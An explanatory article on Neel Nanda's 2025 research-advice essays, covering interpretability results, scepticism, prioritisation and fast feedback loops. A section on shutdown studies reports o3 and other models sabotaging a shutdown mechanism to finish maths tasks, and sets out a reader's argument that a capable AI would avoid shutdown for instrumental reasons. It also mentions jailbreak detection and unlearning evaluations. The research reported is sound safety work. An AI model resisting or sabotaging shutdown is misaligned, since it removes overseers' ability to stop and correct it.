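# Neel Nanda's 2025 advice on truth-seeking, prioritisation and speed in research

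## Nanda's research and mentoring before the post

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published *My Research Process: Key Mindsets*, an essay of research advice, on 27 April 2025. He argues that researchers need to doubt their own results constantly and actively, check regularly that their current task is the best one available, and work fast, by which he mostly means testing ideas soon after having them. The essay is the second of four posts in the sequence *How I Think About My Research Process*. The last two cover research taste and writing machine-learning papers.

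### Mechanistic interpretability and Nanda's way into it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of AI models through their internals. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. It combines them with a prompt through layers of simple arithmetic, producing intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to an answer. Anyone with access to the model can see all of these numbers, but nobody knows in advance what they mean. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda compared the work to biology. Training, like evolution, repeatedly nudges a system towards better performance, with no pressure for the result to make sense to a human, and the researcher has to work out what structure emerged. He cares about this for safety reasons, because it is hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether it is being helpful or telling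 people what they want to hear.

Nanda finished a degree in pure mathematics at Cambridge in 2020, having already interned at two trading firms, according to his short biography, *About Me*. He then spent a year interning at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In September 2023 he told the podcast The Inside View, in *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, that all three internships had been a bit of a mess and that nothing he did there had clicked. He next worked at the AI company Anthropic under Chris Olah, who founded the field of mechanistic interpretability, and then worked independently for a period.

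The independent work produced the result that persuaded him to stay. Other researchers had noticed that a small network trained on arithmetic may first memorise its examples and then, much later, abruptly start to get unseen ones right, an effect with the name "grokking". Nanda opened up a one-layer network that had learned to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It worked by rotation. Each number *a* becomes an angle *wa*, with *w* chosen so that 113 steps lead back to the start of the circle. Adding *a* and *b* then means turning by one angle and after that by the other, and the circle takes care of the remainder for free. The network held the sines and cosines of its 113 possible inputs in what amounts to a lookup table, and combined them by a school identity:

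cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)·cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)·sin(*wb*)

Nanda had not expected the model to use trigonometry, and he concluded that researchers who aren't open to surprise will miss what a model is doing.

Nanda also studied a network that an earlier team had trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. That team had found the state of the board in the network's activations using probes, which are small classifiers trained to test whether activations encode a given fact. Oddly, the simplest kind, a linear probe, which looks for a single direction in the space of activations, could not tell black pieces from white ones. Nanda discovered that linear probes work well when trained to separate the current player's pieces from the opponent's. This distinction is more useful to the network because it plays both sides. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) published the finding in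 *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* and showed that simple vector arithmetic on this representation controls the network's behaviour.

Nanda treated the project as a test of how fast he could work, and he had the core result in about twenty hours. For part of that time he had no clear next step, so he plotted whatever he could. He compared two games that differed only in their last move and found a neuron whose behaviour made sense only after he swapped the colours on every other turn. This gave him a hypothesis, which he confirmed with a quick probe. He later warned against generalising from the case because he thought he had been lucky.

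### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons in language models seemed to respond to unrelated things, which made it harder to interpret a network one neuron at a time. In 2023 Nanda gave the example of a neuron that fires for Barack Obama, for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and for list variables in computer code. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept gets a direction in the space of activations, and these directions are almost at right angles to one another. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of such directions.

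The drawback is that overlapping concepts can interfere with each other, but this seldom happens when the concepts are rare. If two unrelated concepts each appear with probability *p*, both appear together with probability *p*², and exactly one appears with probability 2*p*(1−*p*). At *p* = 1/1000, both appear in one case in a million and exactly one appears in roughly one in 500, so the network almost never receives the combination that would cause interference.

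A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. The researcher trains a small second network to rewrite each list of activations as a much longer list, nearly all of it zeros, from which the original can be rebuilt. Researchers hope that each entry in the longer list has a meaning a person can read. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about a contest in which several teams searched for a goal that Anthropic researchers had trained into a language model, and a team with an SAE won by a wide margin. But Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, described SAEs as the field's biggest bet and said they had not lived up to initial expectations.

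In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to introduce the idea of superposition, disputed the premise itself. He argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the original evidence, and that most neurons in modern models have one main function. Nanda thinks this is too loose a use of the word "readable", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

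Nanda's hopes for the field had shrunk by 2025. He once thought it worth trying to understand everything important inside a model, but he came to prefer partial understanding that helps with a specific safety problem. His team explained this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He wrote the research advice midway through the change.

### The MATS stream

Most of Nanda's experience of other people's research comes from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. By September 2023 he was mentoring nine scholars at once, mostly in his evenings. He told The Inside View that a project could produce good research with about two hours of his time a week, because the scholars did most of the work on their own. He suggested experiments, offered an outside perspective and helped when they got stuck.

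The main programme now runs full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, and MATS's *Summer 2026* reports that Nanda has worked with about 60 scholars. His stream has an extra stage of selection. For the round that began in autumn 2025, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem they chose and to send him a write-up. The best 32 or so joined a five-week online phase, which ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs. About eight of them went on to work in person for twelve weeks, again in pairs. Each pair wrote a paper and had an hour and a half of Nanda's time a week. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice from November 2025, shows that he kept the five-week phase at the same size for the following round.

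Nanda says his main job as a mentor is to lend scholars his research taste, the judgement behind open-ended decisions such as which problem to take up or when to abandon one. This judgement takes years to acquire, because researchers find out only slowly whether a decision was right, but using it takes very little time.

### Earlier versions of the advice

Much of the 2025 advice already appears in the 2023 interview, where Nanda described three modes of working. In the confirming mode, he assumes that the model makes sense, guesses how it works, and runs experiments that should succeed if the guess is right. When things go suspiciously well, he worries that he is fooling himself and switches to red-teaming, looking for experiments that would break the hypothesis. When he is too confused to have a hypothesis, he tries to gain surface area, his term for the accumulated knowledge and intuition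 a researcher has about a problem. He does this by plotting things and following his curiosity without much of a plan. He thought this last mode had been his most productive and the source of his biggest insights.

Nanda's interviewer objected that starting with guesses seemed to conflict with his advice elsewhere to stay open to surprise. Nanda replied that guesses make surprise possible, because someone with no idea what is going on will find it hard to notice what is odd. As a test, he suggested setting a five-minute timer and trying to write down several explanations for what the model is doing. Someone who comes up with four is in a much stronger position than someone who comes up with none, provided they remember that all four are probably wrong.

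He was also one of three researchers who gave structured interviews for L Rudolf L's *A model of research skill* (2024). L Rudolf L, who had gone through MATS under a different mentor, also talked less formally with several others, and divided research skill into taste, paranoia about one's results, and communication. L Rudolf L does not separate Nanda's views from the rest and cautions that the interviewees might not endorse the model, so it is weak evidence of what Nanda thought at the time. *A model of research skill* also makes a good argument for why mentors help. A large machine-learning experiment may take a month, while an hour's conversation with an experienced researcher can yield feedback on ten ideas, which is worse than an experiment's feedback but thousands of times faster.

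L Rudolf L and Nanda differ on paranoia, at least in emphasis. L Rudolf L nearly left it off the list, having heard that many people pick it up after a single round of peer review. In 2025, Nanda treated it as something that even experienced researchers fail at all the time.

### The first post: four stages

Nanda (2025) divided a research project into four stages in *How I Think About My Research Process*, published the day before the Key Mindsets post. Each stage has what he calls a north star, the single goal that its decisions should serve.

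Ideation is choosing a problem. *My Research Process* gives its north star as finding a fruitful problem, though the first post doesn't name one. Nanda advises people doing their first or second project to rely on a mentor for this stage and read only a few key papers, because deep knowledge of a literature takes time and is easier to gain after some hands-on work.

The goal of exploration is to gain information, and its main result is often a better question than the one the project began with. That first question may be as broad as what changes inside a language model when a company trains it to chat. The researcher runs many quick experiments, looks at the data in many ways, and keeps a running document of the most interesting results.

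Understanding starts once the researcher can write down a hypothesis and say what evidence would count for or against it. Nanda's example is whether chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the end-of-turn marker. He describes the north star both as convincing yourself of a key hypothesis and as gaining evidence for and against it. The second description is the safer guide, because someone who sets out to be convinced already favours the hypothesis.

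Distillation turns the findings into a few claims that a sceptical stranger could accept. The standard of proof is higher than in the understanding stage, because the stranger has not seen everything the researcher has. Nanda typically tells his scholars to start distilling a month before a conference deadline. Writing exposes holes and missing experiments, so the researcher may have to return to understanding or even to exploration.

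Of the 2023 modes, gaining surface area has become exploration, while confirming and red-teaming belong mainly to understanding. The stages now have an order, so researchers can be wrong about which one they are in. Nanda thinks this explains why junior researchers so often get stuck early in a project. They believe they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring, so they expect to have a clear goal, a hypothesis and an obvious next step, and feel bad when they have none. He advises them to accept the confusion as normal, use standard ways to gain surface area, and judge each week by how much they learned.

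The diagnosis is plausible, and the Othello project fits it well. Nanda got stuck several times during that project, and got going again by doing something crude and looking at the result. But he offers the diagnosis as an opinion, without cases of scholars who got unstuck this way. People also stall for more ordinary reasons, such as a bad problem or weak programming, and more exploring would not help them much.

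### What the advice rests on

Nanda bases the sequence on having supervised more than 20 papers and on what has worked in his own projects. He warns that it is heavily coloured by his own experience and may not generalise. He wrote it for people in mechanistic interpretability, where an experiment can take minutes, and hoped it would also apply to other empirical sciences with fast experiments.

In the Key Mindsets post, Nanda discusses mentoring in general and says that helping people prioritise is one of the main ways he adds value as a mentor. He doesn't list mistakes that MATS scholars made or report how often any mistake occurred.

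Supervising twenty papers is a lot of experience, but some of those papers may be wrong. One of the first papers from Nanda's MATS mentoring described the algorithm by which small networks learn to combine permutations. By September 2023, he had told The Inside View that later research suggested he and his co-authors had got the algorithm wrong, though he had not yet read the rebuttal. His own career is also an uncertain guide, because he told 80,000 Hours that he owed his early success mostly to luck, particularly in entering a tiny field just before it grew. The scholars he mentored had passed a demanding selection process, so habits that suit them may suit a typical beginner less well.

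Nanda credits Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro as co-author of the first post, but not of the Key Mindsets post. For the first post, he gave the model about 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of his old blog posts and a long voice memo, and he thanks four people for help and feedback. Because the model worked from his earlier writing, the close match between what Nanda said in 2023 and what he published in 2025 shows that his views were stable, but adds no independent support for them.

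## April 2025: how to avoid believing false results

According to *My Research Process*, many research findings are false by default, and researchers who aren't sceptical enough can't tell, because working without enough scepticism feels just like doing research. Nanda thinks resolving to be more sceptical achieves little. Someone who looks for mistakes only when something seems off will miss the worst ones, because a wrong result that fits everyone's expectations doesn't seem off. He therefore wants researchers to check their work routinely, and he describes how to do this in the exploration, understanding and distillation stages.

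### Exploration

The main mistake in exploration is to settle on one or two ideas and miss what is going on. Nanda advises people who have a plausible hypothesis to ask, before moving on, whether any odd results remain unexplained, whether a few more experiments would teach them something, and what else could produce the same observations. Another researcher, especially a mentor, is a good source of alternative explanations, and a language model is an easy one to consult.

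Nanda also warns against too much scepticism. Some people won't follow up a promising idea until they have proved it, so they never work out the implications they would need to design a good test. Briefly holding a false belief does little harm at this stage, provided the researcher keeps trying to disprove it and takes in plenty of varied information. For the same reason, he is happy for people to spend time on a single prompt.

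Nanda finds textbook hypothesis testing misleading here because it implies that a researcher can list all the hypotheses. He thinks most of the probability should normally go to "something I haven't thought of yet". He still likes to think in a Bayesian way, asking how likely an observation was under each hypothesis and shifting belief towards the hypotheses that made it likely. He considers explicit numbers overkill in most cases.

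Suppose a researcher assigns a probability of 0.3 to a favourite hypothesis, 0.2 to a dull explanation, and 0.5 to everything else. An experiment then gives the result that the favourite hypothesis predicted.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of this result | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Dull explanation | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
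| Something not thought of | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Each number in the last column is that row's product divided by 0.58, the sum of the products. The prediction came true, but the favourite rises only to 0.41, partly because the dull explanation made the result almost as likely. If the result had had a chance of only 0.1 under the dull explanation, the favourite would have reached 0.52.

The weak point is the 0.4, because nobody can calculate how well an unknown hypothesis predicts anything. If it were 0.1, the favourite would end at 0.56, and if it were 0.8, the favourite would end at 0.31, about where it started. Researchers therefore can't use the arithmetic to decide how confident to be. It works better for comparing two hypotheses that they can state explicitly.

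### Understanding

Nanda relies on that comparison in the understanding stage. He asks whether a result was more likely under hypothesis A or hypothesis B, whereas the typical mistake is to ask only whether the favourite hypothesis predicted it. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, the May 2025 post that closes the sequence, he returns to an example of why a successful prediction isn't enough, his own mistaken paper on how small networks combine permutations. He had worked out the algorithm he expected before the key evidence came in, and he felt very confident, but the network's real algorithm was a different one that happened to involve the same branch of mathematics.

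Case studies bring a different danger at this stage, because people select the best examples without meaning to. Suppose a method for labelling parts of a network gives sensible labels 20% of the time. A researcher who looks at fifty parts and prints the best five will show five successes. Five parts chosen at random would include one success on average, and all five would succeed only about once in 3,000 draws. Nanda therefore wants case studies to come from a random sample, or at least to cover several examples if there are only a few to choose from. He also expects more quantitative evidence at this stage than in exploration.

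He makes one exception, for claims that something exists. His example is the finding that some concepts in a sparse autoencoder need more than one dimension to represent. A single case proves such a claim, however hard the researcher had to look for it. *Highly Opinionated Advice* adds that the case has to be trustworthy, and a long search makes this harder to ensure. If a pattern arises by luck once in a thousand times, someone who checks 10,000 candidates will find about ten examples in pure noise. An existence claim also doesn't show how common the thing is, though readers may well assume it is common.

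### Distillation

Researchers writing up their work are tempted to choose the story that looks best. Nanda says they do this by exaggerating results, leaving out important limitations, or not publishing negative results. He says he can usually tell when a paper exaggerates, and he thinks far less of a paper if he notices a serious limitation it doesn't mention. He thinks more highly of a paper that acknowledges the problem and partly answers it.

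One way to avoid believing false results is to match the wording of a claim to the evidence. *Highly Opinionated Advice* distinguishes between saying that something happened at least once, that it happens across many settings, and that the evidence for it is only suggestive. Nanda also wants authors to check their experiments before they start writing, if possible by reimplementing them in a different way. Ideally they would do this for every experiment worth mentioning, and otherwise for at least three quarters.

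Nanda argues that candour benefits researchers, because the experienced researchers whose opinion matters most are the hardest to fool. He has had only positive feedback for publishing negative results, including his team's on sparse autoencoders. But a disappointing paper does less harm to a well-known team leader than to a student who needs a first publication. Nanda concedes much of this in *Highly Opinionated Advice*, where he calls his own position fortunate and says he isn't sure whether admitting limitations makes a paper easier or harder to publish. He tells the people he mentors to do the best science they can for most of the project, and to adapt the paper for a conference at the end. If those changes make the paper worse, they can undo them in the version they post online.

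### The estimate that half of papers are useless

Nanda estimates that at least 50% of papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough. He doesn't say which field he means or how he would recognise a useless paper, and he gives no count. The figure is useful mainly as a sign of how much he distrusts the papers he reads.

*Highly Opinionated Advice* cites replication rates from psychology, where researchers often report a p-value, the chance of seeing a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. Across 103 attempts to repeat published findings, 74% of those with a p-value of 0.005 or less held up, but only 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05 did. Nanda says such tests are fairly rare in machine learning, so the rates don't carry over. The rates also don't address his usual complaint, which is that researchers misinterpret their results. Repeating an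 experiment exposes flukes, but a result can replicate every time and still have a much duller cause than the researchers believe.

He also mentions a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that gave some papers to two separate sets of reviewers and compared their decisions. He was unimpressed by how often the two sets agreed. Their disagreement is a reason not to treat conference acceptance as proof of quality, but it doesn't show whether the papers were correct. Neither measurement tests his 50% figure.

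### A random vector that worked as well

One of Nanda's most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that its authors didn't test a simple, boring explanation for the results. An example comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems. They also proposed a way to make models fail the biology and computing questions. The first version, called CUT, retrained a model so that hazardous text pushed its activations in a direction they associated with being a novice. A natural explanation for why the method worked was that the model now handled the subject as a novice would.

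After the first release, the authors ran more ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a method to see whether it matters. They swapped the novice direction for a random vector of the same length, and CUT worked just as well. They concluded that CUT had worked by making the activations very large and replaced it with a simpler method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU).

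RMU trains the model to minimise the sum of two terms, the second multiplied by a weight *α*:

‖*h*(hazardous text) − *c*·*u*‖² + *α*·‖*h*(harmless text) − *h*₀(harmless text)‖²

Here *h* stands for the activations at one layer of the model in training, and *h*₀ for those of the original model. *u* is a fixed random vector of length 1, and *c* sets how far away the target is. The first term moves the activations for hazardous text towards a distant and meaningless point, which the later layers process poorly. The second term keeps the activations for other text where they were.

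On the model Zephyr-7B, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the computer security ones, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The dull explanation also accounts for the side effects. Accuracy on MMLU's ordinary virology questions dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is close to guessing. When Li and colleagues used an automated attack to try to force hazardous answers out of another retrained model, it produced gibberish. They took this as a sign that the unlearning was robust, but a model that can no longer process the subject would produce gibberish too.

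Later papers support and refine this explanation. An analysis in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) suggests that RMU works when *c* is larger than the normal size of the activations for hazardous text. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that, in a test of a related method on Zephyr-7B, a random target vector worked only when it stayed the same throughout training. A fixed vector cut accuracy on the hazardous questions from 54.4% to 26.5%. Drawing a new vector at every step failed because successive updates pulled in different directions and undid each other.

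The original control also drew its random vector from a narrow range of directions. Li and colleagues chose every entry from between 0 and 1, and because none is negative, two vectors made this way point in broadly similar directions. The cosine of the angle between them is about 0.75, compared with about 0 for unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions. Their experiment therefore shows that the novice direction was unnecessary, but not that any direction would work.

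Nanda has since used RMU to argue for ablations, and credits follow-up work with overturning the original explanation. The authors did that work themselves and describe it in an appendix. The case also complicates what he says about useless papers. The wrong explanation would have misled anyone who wanted to learn how models store knowledge, but it did no harm to people who only wanted a model to fail the test.

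### Apparent resistance to shutdown

In July 2025 Nanda and his colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan looked for a boring explanation of a much more alarming result. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had given models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's model o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even after being told to allow it. The models may have been trying to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tests whether they were just trying to finish the maths.

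The experiment used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The user told it to fetch tasks one at a time with a command and to submit all the answers at the end. The third task came with a message that using the command again would shut the model down, so a model that obeyed could not submit its answers. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model used the command immediately. Saving its work first counted as a failure, which made the test stricter than Palisade's. They ran each condition 1,000 times.

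| Condition | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown comes before every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the answers are in | 100% |

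OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each. A desire to survive should show most clearly when a model faces deletion and replacement, but no sign of it appeared there. The researchers only had to change the prompt and read Gemini's written reasoning, without looking inside the models. In the failed runs, Gemini wrote that it had to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of the failures that followed an advance warning, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

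Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, and Google DeepMind accepts that resistance might reappear with more runs or in a different environment. The clearer prompt specified which instruction took priority, but it also instructed the model to keep using the command, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. The rise from 84% to 100% therefore isn't all due to clearer priorities.

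Palisade's follow-up is harder to explain by ambiguous instructions. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, the strongest prompt told models that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer prompts reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models still resisted often. Nanda and Rajamanoharan tried Palisade's prompts in their own environment and found that these worked less well than their own. They concluded that behaviour this sensitive to wording is poor evidence for a strong survival drive, though it does not rule out a mild preference. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a 2026 paper covering more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, confirms that the wording matters a great deal. It also reports that several leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotage the shutdown to complete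 a task. Palisade says it never claimed that the models had a survival drive, and agrees with Nanda that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of the behaviour.

One reader of the DeepMind study also objected that the advance warning was already fairly clear, since you wouldn't hide your pen if a teacher had told you to let someone take it during a maths quiz. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because players expect a strange announcement to be part of the game. This fits Gemini's reasoning, but it also weakens the reassuring results, because a model that treats the situation as a possible game when it resists may also do so when it complies.

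Another reader thought the study missed the point. A switched-off AI can't achieve any goal, so a capable AI has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on survival. The reader argued that the models had followed this reasoning and complied only because an explicit instruction outweighed it. Developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut an AI might discover. The researchers accepted that the models reasoned this way about the task in hand, but thought this much less dangerous than a goal that a model keeps across situations. To them, the problem looked manageable if a sentence in the prompt could reliably make models put human control first.

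The experiment can't settle this disagreement, because both sides expect the model to comply again once it gets a clear instruction. Readers also suggested a better test, in which the model is given its goal through training, so that shutdown conflicts with something other than the prompt. One of the researchers expected the model to resist more strongly in that case.

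## April 2025: how to choose what to do and do it quickly

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his team began the shutdown study expecting simple methods to fail, and ended it once those methods worked. In *My Research Process*, he argues that decisions like this often make the difference between a great project and a failed one, because researchers always have far more possible experiments than they have time to run.

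### Goals, plans and reviews

Nanda thinks good prioritisation requires a clear goal, judgement about which actions serve it, and time set aside to ask whether the current task does. Beginners may lack the judgement, but they can set a goal and make the time straight away. Nanda says it's often easy to think of something better to do, but by default nothing prompts people to try.

He writes down goals at three levels. The goal of the whole project is usually months away. A sub-goal is the aim of the current part of the project, over some weeks. An objective is a concrete result the researcher wants within days. For example, in a project on how chat models keep track of a request, the sub-goal might be to find out whether they store a summary at the end of the user's turn, and the objective might be to have a probe working there by Friday. With these written down, someone who has spent two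 days improving their charts can see that the work serves none of the three.

Nanda also recommends writing a plan, at least for the current stage, and estimating how long each step will take. He expects people to depart from it a lot, but writing it exposes unnecessary steps and questions that somebody else could answer. He wouldn't usually spend more than a few hours on it, though a longer plan is worthwhile if a mentor will give good feedback. Researchers can overrule that feedback, because they know their specific problem much better than the mentor. When they are stuck, he suggests setting a timer for five minutes and listing things they could do.

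Nanda advises researchers to separate deciding what to do from doing it, so that they can work on an experiment without worrying about whether it's the best one. He recommends that they check their priorities at least once a day and review them at more length once a week. The weekly review covers the current goal, progress towards it, what took the most time and what got in the way. Researchers also ask what confuses them, what they might be missing, and how to change their approach to avoid repeating a mistake.

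Nanda says people would be shocked at how well it works to ask someone whether they're doing the best thing for the project's goals. He gives no examples, but the question takes so little time that it's worth asking even if it only helps occasionally. It works less well for a beginner who can't tell which of two experiments is better, because asking it every day won't give them that judgement.

### Which step to take first

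For more on prioritisation, Nanda refers readers to *Research as a stochastic decision process*, an essay by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2018). Steinhardt considers projects with several uncertain parts that must all succeed, and his rule is to start with whichever part is most informative per unit of time. A short step that may well fail is very informative, because its failure saves the time that the later steps would have taken. Steinhardt used to start with the easiest part, and often found that the hard part was impossible and his earlier work was wasted. Starting with the hardest part isn't quite right either, because a part can be hard only because it takes a long time.

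Suppose step A takes 2 days and has a 50% chance of success, while step B takes 10 days and has a 90% chance. The researcher gives up if either fails.

- Starting with A takes 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 days on average.
- Starting with B takes 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 days on average.

The project has a 45% chance of success in either order, but starting with A saves almost five days on average. In general, the step with the higher chance of failure per day should go first. For a step that takes time *t* and succeeds with probability *p*, this is (1−*p*)/*t*, which is 0.25 for A and 0.01 for B.

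Sorting the steps by this ratio minimises expected time if their chances of success are independent. Swapping two neighbouring steps doesn't affect the expected time spent on the others, so a swap can improve any order that breaks the rule. Steinhardt thought that minimising expected time became impractical with more than two steps because a researcher would have to compare every possible order, but sorting makes that comparison unnecessary.

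This calculation assumes that failures are discovered only at the end of a step. Steinhardt's preferred method assumes that they can appear at any moment, and ranks steps by −ln(*p*)/*t*. Both methods put A and B in the same order, but they can give different orders when the steps are close. For a half-hour step with a 90% chance of success and a four-hour step with a 40% chance, the first calculation puts the short step first, while Steinhardt's puts the long one first by a small margin. Researchers have only rough guesses for these numbers, so such near-ties hardly matter.

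Steinhardt expects a larger gain from looking for evidence that is quick to get about every step before completing any of them. Before preparing a huge dataset, for instance, he would download a few thousand examples and check that they were suitable. He reports that he made little progress for over a year before he adopted this approach, and afterwards completed a project every four months on average. He acknowledges that other changes contributed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from this approach.

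### Short feedback loops

Nanda values speed highly when he hires people. He mainly means a short feedback loop (the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result) rather than long hours. Researchers usually start out confused and need each result to decide what to try next, so they can't run all their experiments at once. Thirty experiments in sequence would take six working weeks at one a day, but less than a week at one an hour.

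He suggests testing code on the smallest model available and training on a little data first to see whether an idea shows promise. If a long training run is unavoidable, researchers can add tests that show early whether it's failing. He likes notebooks, which run code piece by piece, and tools that let him plot data however he wants. These may be slower for any one experiment, but they make it quicker to try an unexpected idea. Specialised code becomes more useful in distillation, when researchers may repeat the same kind of run many times.

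Nanda also recommends logging time and looking back at what could have gone faster. He thinks inefficiencies are often easy to fix but hard to notice, such as doing a tedious task that a language model could do. The largest waste is spending weeks or months on a direction that was never going to work. To find out as soon as possible whether a direction is doomed, he picks out the confident predictions of a hypothesis, or the assumptions that made a topic seem interesting, and tests them with several quick, crude experiments.

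His criterion for choosing between experiments is information gained per unit of time. He doesn't define information, but information theory provides one way to measure it. Suppose a researcher thinks a hypothesis is equally likely to be true or false, which amounts to one bit of uncertainty. An experiment that gives the right verdict with probability *q*, whichever is the case, provides on average

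1 + *q*·log₂(*q*) + (1−*q*)·log₂(1−*q*) bits.

| Illustrative experiment | Days | Chance of the right verdict | Bits gained | Bits per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick and fairly reliable | 1 | 80% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Quick but unreliable | 1 | 60% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Slow and conclusive | 10 | 99% | 0.92 | 0.09 |

By this criterion, the slow experiment is worse than the fairly reliable quick one but much better than the unreliable quick one. Repeating the unreliable experiment won't help much if every run has the same flaw. A slow, conclusive experiment is therefore the better choice when no quick one can distinguish the hypotheses well. Nanda thinks this is more likely by the distillation stage, when researchers know which question they need to answer. During exploration, they can estimate how long an experiment will take much better than how useful it will be, so he prefers to start with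 the fast ones.

Another weakness of Nanda's quick, crude experiments is that they are better at revealing a promising effect than at proving there isn't one. Steinhardt points out that a failed attempt rules out only one way of carrying out an idea, perhaps 0.1% of the possible ways. He wants to know why it failed before he gives up on the whole approach.

### Rabbit holes, switching and haste

Nanda tells researchers to drop less promising directions ruthlessly, but warns that people who switch all the time learn nothing. Some of his readers get stuck in rabbit holes, while others suffer from analysis paralysis, waiting for a perfect opportunity that doesn't exist. He says readers probably know which way they tend to err, and should follow the advice that fits them and ignore the rest.

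This assumes that people can diagnose themselves, which Nanda doubts when it comes to scepticism. A rabbit hole could feel like persistence, and constant switching like open-mindedness. The same person may make both mistakes, taking weeks to choose a question and then sticking with it for too long. Nanda's time logs and weekly reviews would be better evidence than a hunch. Someone who has reported the same obstacle three weeks in a row may be in a rabbit hole. Someone who has started five directions in a month and finished no experiments is probably switching too much.

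*Exploit or Explore?*, an empirical study of how scientific labs allocate their resources, provides some outside evidence that exploring is worthwhile. In its simulations, the labs' output and citations fell substantially if they didn't explore. But findings about a lab's resource allocation don't show when a researcher should abandon a particular experiment.

Nanda also considers the objection that people who hurry write sloppy code and lose time to bugs later. He calls this a hard balance and mostly recommends trying things and seeing how they go. That works for bugs that crash a program, but people may never notice a bug that produces a plausible result. His better reply is that many ways of going faster don't require carelessness. For example, choosing a more informative experiment saves time without rushing the work. He also tells people to keep making time to think.

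### Acting without knowing the right step

Even researchers who prioritise well are left very unsure what to do next. Nanda says he has struggled with this uncertainty himself and misses the certainty of pure mathematics. He advises researchers to weigh the noisy evidence, make a best guess, act on it, and notice if it stops looking like the best option. He adds that in practice there is no right answer. This goes too far, because prioritising would be pointless if some steps weren't better than others. His advice would still hold if he claimed only that nobody can identify the best step in advance, and that waiting often won't help.

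Nanda thinks beginners have especially little to lose, because most of the value of an early project is what they learn from it. This argument works better for small decisions than for large ones, since a poor choice of experiment may become obvious the same afternoon, but a poor choice of problem can take months to notice. A student with ten weeks to produce something for a job application may not have time to try another problem.

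### The decision to give sparse autoencoders lower priority

In March 2025, a month before the Key Mindsets post, Nanda's team had to decide whether to continue its research on SAEs. The team had already released a large set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that this took about 20 petabytes of storage and as much computing power as training GPT-3. Smith, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and colleagues then reported negative results and announced that they would give fundamental SAE research lower priority.

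Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers can't directly check whether an SAE has found the right ones. The team reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already be competitive on some practical task. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those with a jailbreak, which is wording designed to make a model comply when it would normally refuse. The detector also had to work on jailbreaks that weren't in its training data. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations and might pick up accidental features of the training prompts. The team expected a probe limited to a few readable SAE entries to avoid this.

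The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, which included new jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but only asked for something like repeating it in capital letters. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and about 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe using a single SAE entry couldn't fit the training data. One using about twenty entries fit the data but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the activations as the original SAEs reconstructed them. These lost 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.048 on the new ones, which suggests the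 SAEs had discarded information the task needed.

SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the training data. One SAE entry, which seemed to respond to question marks, was among the best at separating the training prompts because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this clue and others like it. Doing so probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

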